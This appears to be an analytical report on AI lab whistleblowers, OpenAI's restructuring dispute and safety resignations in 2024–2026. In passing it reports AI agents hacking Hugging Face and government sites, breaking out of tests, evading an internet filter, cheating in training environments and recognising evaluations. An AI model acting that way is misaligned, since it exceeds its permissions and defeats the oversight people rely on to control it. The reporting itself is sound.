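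New York's attorney general can receive warnings about any danger but needs a legal basis to act on them. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists her options, including laws on data security and hacking. From January 2027, she can also enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report incidents. Until then, she could have no obvious law to use against a reckless launch, even if she receives a well-documented warning about it.

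On 5 October the New York City Council held its own hearing on AI. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Coxon, Kokotajlo and former Google DeepMind employee Alex Turner were due to speak. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited other current and former lab employees to come forward, publicly or in confidence.

Coxon told the council that on the current path, humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Councillors could not check this forecast the way senators could have checked what Saunders told them about security. But the hearing also made the labs answer questions in public. Menin asked their representatives to quantify the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer declined, saying that 1 percent would be as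 unacceptable as 20, and that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. Menin called this flippant, but the answer was useful because critics can now ask OpenAI to show them that case for each new model.

One proposal before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. The reward could cover years of lost income, while protection against retaliation can at best restore what a whistleblower had before speaking out. But it would help only people who report illegal conduct, because companies aren't fined for risks that are legal.

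#### The threat to state laws

Congress could also take some of these protections away. Whistleblower groups, including the National Whistleblower Center (2025), wrote in December 2025 to oppose any measure that would override state AI laws, because it would remove protections that staff already had. In June 2026 Trahan and Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that included its own whistleblower protections but would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. Federal rules would have replaced California's and New York's frontier safety laws, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

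The draft was split into separate bills, and the part on frontier safety became the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of November, Trahan was reworking the act to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the change. Whether California's protections survive may therefore depend on how they compare with a future federal law and who makes that comparison.

### What the labs have put in writing

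Publishing a whistleblowing policy matters because staff can't rely on a policy they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether a lab has broken it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies on safety and found that only OpenAI had published its full policy, which it did after the scandal over its exit agreements.

In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and to let anyone bound by such a clause say that it existed. It also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework. These commitments are more specific than a general statement of support for open debate, but the company can rewrite the framework.

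All three labs have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats protecting people who give authorities information about serious risks as a sign of a healthy safety culture. The code is voluntary and doesn't give employees the right to send the same information to a newspaper.

| What the letter asked for | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism over risk, and no penalty through earned pay | Mostly: it dropped the ban from standard exit papers and promised not to cancel vested equity, but left some mutual agreements in place | Mostly: its 2024 framework bars terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns | Partly: new hires' terms no longer ban criticism after they leave, but existing British contracts did in early November 2026 |
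| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly: an anonymous company hotline | Partly: anonymous reports to the official in charge of the framework, with a route to the board if they concern that official | Partly: a general company helpline |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public, with trade secrets protected | Partly: its policy protects reports inside the company and to government | Partly: the promise on safety concerns covers public criticism | No specific public promise known |
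| No retaliation for making confidential information public after other routes fail | No public promise known | No public promise known | No public promise known |

The labs have conceded most on criticism, which embarrasses them but reveals no secrets, and least on confidential information. It is also hard for outsiders to check whether labs keep their written promises. OpenAI's policy against retaliation, for example, did not settle whether the company dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 because of their criticism.

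The letter deserves little credit for the progress in the table's first row. OpenAI and, by its own account, Anthropic had begun dropping their bans on criticism before the letter came out, and Google's concession came more than two years later. Later that June, OpenAI promised to treat former staff equally in share sales, which fits the letter's wording on vested benefits. The letter may have contributed to that promise, but reporters were already pressing the company on the same point.

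Much of the legislation also began before the letter. The EU wrote its whistleblower directive in 2019 and had settled the AI Act's rule on reporting before June 2024. SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed, already contained whistleblower protections when the letter appeared. The governor vetoed the bill that September, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who had introduced it, included whistleblower protections again in SB 53.

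The best evidence of the letter's influence is Grassley's bill, which came eleven months later. It would protect people who report dangers that break no law, a protection the signatories said existing law lacked. Kokotajlo campaigned for the bill at a National Whistleblower Day event in 2025, according to KKC, and Sayidali and colleagues cite the letter in arguing for it. The Office of Senator Grassley's *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives more weight to the contracts, blaming restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements for discouraging disclosures to Congress. Former employees had also exposed those agreements, so the bill owes a good deal to people who left and spoke out, even if the letter was only part of what they did.

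## Former employees in the dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure

OpenAI lost very little by letting former staff criticise it, but it had much more at stake in the plan it announced in December 2024, because investors had made billions of dollars conditional on a new structure. Former employees fought the plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, in a federal court and in a letter to two state attorneys general. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part they most objected to, though they were far from the plan's only opponents.

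### What the nonprofit controlled

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It raised $130.5 million from donors, far less than it needed for computing power. In 2019 it therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it.

Not for Private Gain (2025), the open letter to the attorneys general, describes several safeguards in this arrangement. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. A majority of the board had to be independent, with no equity in OpenAI. The nonprofit would control any AGI the company built. OpenAI's charter also included a "stop-and-assist" promise to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

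Under the December 2024 plan, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and would run the whole business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

Suppose tests suggest that a new model is too dangerous to release, but holding it back would cost investors $5 billion. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's board had to put its mission first, and an attorney general could sue it if it didn't. The directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh the public benefit against the shareholders' $5 billion. If they get the balance wrong, the letter argued, they can be sued only by shareholders, who will usually want more weight on profit.

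Investors had reportedly balked at the nonprofit's power since its board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, a journalist's analysis of the dispute.

### Twelve former employees go to court

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked the judge to accept a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets people outside a lawsuit offer information or arguments. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed it for them.

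*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Most had worked on AI safety or policy. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright had also signed the Right to Warn letter.

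The former employees said OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit people who worried about AI safety. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that some turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit to keep the company honest. The brief also argued that under the new structure, shareholders would want the company to race a rival that was ahead, which would make worthless OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help that rival.

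In the declaration where he accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements, Markov also called the charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company. He worked for a competitor by then, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

Testimony about recruitment could matter because a charity holds its assets for a particular purpose, so it has less freedom than an ordinary company to change its plans. If managers told recruits that nonprofit control was permanent, and people took lower offers or turned down rivals as a result, it is harder to argue that this control was only one convenient way to organise the business. Former staff can describe what managers said in job interviews and staff meetings, which no founding document records.

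But this evidence was poorly suited to Musk's lawsuit, because he had to show what OpenAI had promised him, and the twelve worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, after the founders made their original agreements. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that even the charter might have come too late to show what Musk had relied on.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the former employees' brief. She wrote in a footnote that it contained "factual assertions" and didn't help her with the legal questions then before her. The former employees had first-hand knowledge, but judges generally want facts from witnesses whom the other side can question. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier accepted briefs from Delaware's attorney general and from Encode, a civic group.

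### The letter to the attorneys general

The former employees had a better chance with Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI held its charitable assets in California and was incorporated in Delaware, so both officials had a duty to protect its charitable purpose. Unlike Musk, they did not have to show that OpenAI had promised them anything.

*Not for Private Gain* reached them later that April. Ten of its 37 signatories had worked at OpenAI: Page Hedley, Scott Aaronson, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ryan Lowe, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. Fortune counted nine, but an Associated Press report in Newsday also gives ten. Five of the ten had also signed the court brief, so 17 former employees signed one or both documents. The remaining signatories included law professors, civic groups and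 three Nobel laureates.

The letter contained almost no inside information, and anyone could have assembled its case from public sources. Its strongest evidence was Altman's May 2023 testimony to Congress that nonprofit control, profit caps and an independent board kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The signatories asked what had changed by September 2024 to turn these safeguards into obstacles. The former employees' names mainly showed that people who had worked under the old structure thought it was worth keeping.

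They also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spending the money on other good causes. This moved the argument away from how many shares the nonprofit should receive, a question OpenAI could have settled by offering more.

The group also delivered the letter to OpenAI's board. NBC DFW quotes Stiennon's warning that the company might one day build technology that "could get us all killed".

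### OpenAI changes its plan

On 5 May 2025, 24 days after the former employees filed their brief, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, though the business would still become a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter it sent to Bonta ten days later, the nonprofit alone would appoint the company's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The company would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell itself.

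OpenAI told Bonta that it still needed a new structure because its rivals had far more money. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. Many investors had turned OpenAI down because its capped equity was unfamiliar, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changes being made soon.

These reasons explain why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares, but not why it needed to remove the nonprofit's control. *Not for Private Gain* had made the same point in April, and OpenAI in effect conceded this by offering investors ordinary shares in a company that the nonprofit controlled.

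OpenAI denied breaking any promise. In its April 2025 court filing, it rejected the claim that it was "converting" at all and said the nonprofit would continue (OpenAI, 2025). It told Bonta that its mission had never changed and that it had announced the 2019 structure publicly and reported it to his office. It also said the nonprofit had received fair value, set by an independent valuation, for the assets it transferred in 2019. In OpenAI's view, its most powerful critics, above all Musk, were spreading a false story for commercial gain.

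OpenAI quoted the former employees' rejected brief, which had described nonprofit control of the 2019 subsidiary as a "fundamental safeguard", to show that adding a for-profit arm had not betrayed the charity. This was partly fair, because the brief did defend the 2019 arrangement, but the former employees were defending it against OpenAI's plan to end it.

OpenAI's reply is a reasonable defense of its May 2025 plan but not a convincing one of the December plan that preceded it. When the former employees filed their brief, the company told Goldman that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere". Nobody had accused it of closing the nonprofit. The former employees objected that the nonprofit would lose control of the business, as it would have under the December plan.

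### What the nonprofit kept and lost

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 after months of tense negotiation with California's attorney general, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake then worth $130 billion.

Two of the 20 conditions that Bonta and Jennings set for the deal matter most for the former employees' complaint. The first is that on questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the example of the $5 billion delay, the directors can no longer consider the $5 billion. The second is that the nonprofit's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

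The table compares the result with what the letter had asked for.

| What the letter asked for | What the 2025 restructuring did |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of the business | Granted: the nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors |
| The mission ahead of profit in every decision | Partly: it comes first on safety and security, while directors balance it against other interests elsewhere |
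| A duty that attorneys general can enforce | Partly: they still supervise the nonprofit and can hold OpenAI to its agreements with them |
| Capped profits, with the rest going to the public | Refused: investors and staff hold ordinary shares without a cap |
| The stop-and-assist promise | No binding commitment known |
| Nonprofit ownership of AGI | Refused: the company owns its technology, and Microsoft has rights to some models built after AGI |
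| A board independent enough to resist management | Partly: the nonprofit has its own board, but nearly the same people sat on the company's board at the start |

The overlap between the boards weakens the first concession. People who run the company and also oversee it for the nonprofit will seldom overrule themselves. A separate chair for the safety committee helps, but one person can't replace an independent board.

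Losing the profit cap could cost the nonprofit more than its $130 billion stake suggests. In a hypothetical case where investors and staff could have collected at most $1 trillion before reaching their caps, the nonprofit would have received the other $9 trillion if OpenAI became worth $10 trillion. A 26 percent shareholding, roughly what it received in 2025, would be worth $2.6 trillion. If OpenAI were worth only $850 billion, the nonprofit might have received almost nothing under the caps, while 26 percent would be worth about $221 billion. The nonprofit therefore does better under the new rules unless OpenAI becomes enormously valuable. The former employees cared most about that exception, because a company that built AGI might well become that valuable.

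### Former staff as witnesses in 2026

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026. He sought more than $100 billion in damages for the nonprofit and wanted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, removed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). He also wanted the court to undo the 2025 restructuring.

This time the court heard from former employees. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve who had signed the brief. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that her team studied the risks of AGI and worried particularly about a few companies gaining too much power. She testified that OpenAI was research-focused when she joined in 2021 and became "more like a product-focused organization", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She left in 2024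 after the company disbanded her team. Under cross-examination, she agreed that building AGI probably required a lot of money, which was OpenAI's main argument for its for-profit arm.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave more specific evidence in a recorded deposition. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). She also accused him of telling different executives opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she was testifying under oath about her own conversation with Altman.

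Two former board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers cited the testimony of Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever when questioning Altman.

People who had stayed at OpenAI gave evidence in the company's defense. In *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, Miller (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief futurist said Musk had called him a "jackass" at a staff meeting for questioning Musk's commitment to safety. He was one of several witnesses who disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit.

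On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. He argued that he had understood the full extent of the change at OpenAI only in 2023, while the company said he should have known much earlier.

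Former staff knew little that was useful on that point. Campbell and Murati could describe how OpenAI had behaved, but the jury had to decide what Musk knew and when. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The jury didn't rule on Musk's motives or on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal, and a separate antitrust claim remained open.

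The testimony still gave the public information that most former employees can't offer. A confidentiality agreement might have stopped Murati from telling a reporter about the safety review, but it could not excuse her from answering questions under oath. WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* concluded that the case had hurt Altman. He kept his job, however, and OpenAI kept its new structure.

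### Who changed OpenAI's mind

The attorneys general deserve most of the credit for keeping the nonprofit in control. They could sue to block the restructuring, and even an unsuccessful suit could have delayed it past the end of 2025, the deadline for some of OpenAI's funding. OpenAI told Bonta that its board had changed the plan after consulting civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The company had an obvious reason to flatter the official reviewing its plan, but his legal power makes this account believable.

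Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on OpenAI. He eventually lost, but in spring 2025 the outcome was still uncertain and the trial was set for after the investors' deadline, so the company risked having a court later undo its restructuring. But OpenAI repeatedly dismissed Musk as a competitor. It was harder to dismiss former employees that way, and several of them, including Markov, took care to separate their case from his.

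Civic groups had also acted before the former employees. In December, four months before the former employees filed their brief, Encode (2024) announced one that already defended nonprofit control and the stop-and-assist promise. On 9 April, two days before the former employees filed, a coalition of more than 50 California groups petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general had also gone to the court before April. Officials therefore had the legal argument and a political reason to act before the former employees filed.

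Former employees therefore played a supporting part. They asked for nonprofit control and OpenAI agreed to it within weeks, but no document or official credits them with the decision. The strongest case for their influence is that they made the objection harder to dismiss as coming from competitors or people who didn't understand the company. The attorneys general would probably have insisted on some form of nonprofit control anyway.

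Seventeen former employees, three Nobel laureates and two attorneys general did not prevent the removal of OpenAI's profit cap, which limited what investors could earn. Reports before the deal said that some investors had made removing the cap a condition of investing. Investors would accept a nonprofit that appointed the directors, as long as they received ordinary shares.

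## Whether resignations have changed how labs build and test models

The former employees who fought over exit agreements and nonprofit control wanted OpenAI to change legal documents. Jan Leike wanted it to spend more staff time and computing power on safety, which would have left less for products. Meeting a request like his takes far more of a lab's resources than dropping a contract clause, and outsiders have more trouble telling whether the lab has done it.

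### Jan Leike and the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ten months later Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and monitoring.

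Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly within days. They agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and said it was fine if reaching the company's "safety bar" delayed a release. But OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. That may have brought safety researchers closer to the people building products, but it also broke up the only group with a claim to the promised computing power.

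About two weeks after Leike left, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman until that September. Leike had complained about both safety processes and computing power. A committee could improve the processes, but OpenAI did not set aside any computing power in the announcement for the researchers who had run short.

Leike's resignation probably helped bring the committee about, since Altman and Brockman were already answering his criticism in public. But OpenAI was also dealing with the scandal over its exit agreements in those two weeks. The committee later gained the power to stop a release through the conditions attached to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, but Leike had no known part in those conditions. OpenAI made no public concession on computing power, his main practical complaint.

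### Two resignations in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, she wrote that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs. She worried that an advertising business would give OpenAI a reason to exploit this information. The company had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected it to keep that promise at first but doubted that it would later. No public record links any change in OpenAI's advertising to her departure.

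Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in the same week. He had led its Safeguards Research Team since it began in early 2025. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on why chatbots flatter their users. He was well placed to describe how Anthropic tested its models, but he named no model or test in his letter of 9 February. He warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and said he hoped to study poetry.

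Sharma mentioned one project from late in his time at Anthropic, on how AI assistants might "distort our humanity", according to Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns*. But he asked the company for nothing, so it had no request to act on. Anthropic had not commented on his letter when the report appeared.

In its next big decision about safety, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own under certain conditions. The new version of its safety framework took effect on 24 February, 15 days after Sharma's letter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Zarkesh later listed the commitment among the safety policies that had given way to competition. Anthropic had presumably been drafting the change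 for some time, so it was not a response to Sharma, but the public resignation of a safety team's leader did not prevent it.

### What Jacob Coxon said, and who agreed

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In his thread, he said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself. He warned that such systems would soon be able to hack anything and "acquire real power and resources" (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*).

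Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish news report, translates the whole thread. Coxon called the decision to enter the "endgame" an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's internal Slack chat. He was optimistic that American labs could agree on a pace, because the attack on Hugging Face had made such agreements more feasible. He was less hopeful about the global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He also asked lab researchers whether they wanted to begin reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on a superintelligent model without rigorously understanding its mind.

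Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but no longer believed that any company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. His case is unusual because he thought that improving one employer's behaviour, as Leike and Robinson had wanted to do, would not be enough.

His most useful claim about testing, which got less attention, was that models now recognise when someone is testing them. He told Axios this was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently once customers are using it. If he is right, a lab could run every test it has promised and still learn too little about how its models behave in ordinary use.

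Reports disagree about which day Coxon posted the thread. Nolan dates it to Monday, while the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) dates it to Tuesday. Each post's ID on X encodes the time of posting, and the ID of Coxon's first post shows that it went up just after 5 p.m. in California on Tuesday 8 September, when it was already 9 September in Europe.

By 13 September that post had 169 million views, compared with 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's, according to a personal blog (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). X counts views, so the number of people who saw it must be smaller. Lichtenberg (2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*) noted that people had been giving versions of the same warning for some time.

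paddo thinks the thread spread because people still working at the labs confirmed it. The timing allows for that. Judging by the numbers of their posts, Evan Hubinger backed Coxon's account of the fear inside Anthropic within an hour and a half, and Samuel Marks replied that same night. Marks wrote, as Nolan reported, that nobody could yet align these systems dependably and that current methods could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies kept building them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

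Other things helped the thread spread. The Wall Street Journal ran its interview 18 minutes before the first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, so Coxon had evidently planned the publicity in advance. OpenAI announced the same day that an unreleased model had solved a famous math problem. Above all, the July break-ins had made it easier to believe that a lab could lose control of its models.

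Anthropic might have dismissed Coxon as someone who had worked there for four months and had never been on a safety team. But the replies from Hubinger and Marks included one from the head of its alignment research, whom the company couldn't plausibly dismiss on those grounds.

### What the labs had already done

OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work before Coxon resigned. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the company's decisions to August, and Anthropic described its own decisions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* cover OpenAI's decisions in late September.

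| Date in 2026 | What happened | Could Coxon's resignation have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, it came earlier |
| Late July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose, about a week apart, that models broke out of tests; both pause some evaluations | No, it came earlier |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and keeps its largest planned run on hold | No, it came earlier |
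| 28 August | OpenAI ends the hold on its largest run | No, it came earlier |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | No, it came earlier |
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for a coordinated slowdown | No, it came earlier |
| **8 September** | **Coxon resigns** | |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI soon follows | Possibly |
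| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Unlikely: an agent had escaped its network limits on 20 September |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it released that month | Unlikely: the model had failed internal safety tests |

The August pauses were responses to the July break-ins, and OpenAI's pause had partly ended before the resignation. Nolan reported that the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, 11 days before Coxon wrote that the labs were racing.

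Pachocki's post makes it harder to credit Coxon with starting the debate. The Polish RMF24 report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* says that Pachocki asked for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention two days before Coxon did, while running research at one of the two labs that would have to slow down.

OpenAI's decisions in late September had their own triggers. Press Trust of India reports that an agent in training got around a filter meant to limit its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. Either would have been reason enough for OpenAI to stop. The attention Coxon drew may have led executives to act sooner, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

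A cautious step soon after the resignation could also be a coincidence, because the labs were announcing so many. At least five became public in August and September, on 18 and 31 August and on or about 12, 25 and 28 September. On 19 of the 61 days in those months, one of these five followed within four days, so a resignation on a random day would have had almost a one in three chance of being followed that soon by a cautious step.

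### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* supports that date. The essay is the best candidate for a change that Coxon caused, because it contained a new commitment from Anthropic, which he had just left.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on risk can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents hacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause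 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He had not supported calls for a slowdown in 2023, because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

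His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

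Anthropic committed to only the first of the three steps its CEO proposed. Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Banks have a similar arrangement, in which government supervisors work alongside bank employees.

Embedded evaluators could find faults that a test of a finished model would miss. Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reported that Amodei told CNN that when a model misbehaves, developers often find they mistakenly trained it in environments "that encourage the models to cheat". Someone who sees only the finished model may notice the cheating without learning its cause. An evaluator who can inspect the training might catch the bad environment first, if the lab shows her all of the training.

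In the same interview Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He was expressing agreement, not saying that Coxon had changed Amodei's mind. He also claimed that Coxon had been criticising the industry as a whole rather than Anthropic. Coxon did direct much of his criticism at the race, but in his first post he named Anthropic as one of two companies that were not acting responsibly.

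The two chief executives' accounts suggest that their thinking began to change before the resignation. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and the resignation was not one of his two reasons. He took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the July staff letter, which he linked to. Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Neither would gain much from crediting a critic, so their silence about Coxon is only weak evidence that the resignation didn't influence them. The dates they gave are more persuasive because they fit with pauses the public already knew about.

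Coxon may still have affected how others received the plan. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that the resignation brought safety concerns into the mainstream and that the recent hacks made them real, so Amodei could expect a good reception. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all soon expressed support. A rival who refused to admit evaluators that week would have had to justify the refusal to a public that had just read Coxon's thread. This is the most plausible effect of his resignation on the labs, although it can't be separated from the effect of the hacks. Governments were harder to persuade. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to contain Chinese AI.

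Both labs were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a strong reason to appear in control of their technology, regardless of who had just resigned. Nolan reported that Anthropic's listing could value it at almost $2 trillion.

paddo argues that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis but prescribed the opposite remedy, and that his agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". This is too harsh. Coxon had put his hopes in a pacing agreement between American labs, which is close to Amodei's second step, and had raised a temporary ban as something the global race might require. They do differ about who should decide. Coxon objected to private companies making this gamble at all, whereas Anthropic was still choosing its own pace. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

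Anthropic did carry out the first step. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He added that the labs had advocated similar measures in the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. He also proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

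### David Robinson and OpenAI's pace

David Robinson published *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that the company was not taking the care he thought necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise and do more research before developing more capable systems.

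Robinson's model was the nuclear power plant, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). A lab could act on some of this fairly quickly. For example, the monitoring system he described only alerted staff, but a nuclear engineer would expect the machine to shut down first and the staff to investigate afterwards.

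OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. All three relate to his complaint, and the monitoring work comes close to the fault he described. But the company presented them as work already under way. Its two most drastic steps, the training pause and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, also became public before his essay. Nobody has said that he influenced either step, and if he did, it was as an employee.

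The shelved launch also complicates Robinson's argument. Altman and Brockman had said in 2024 that safety could delay a release, and OpenAI held this model back because it failed safety tests. Robinson could reply that a company with enough layers of protection would have found the problem long before it planned a launch. To judge between these accounts, outsiders would need to know when staff first noticed the fault.

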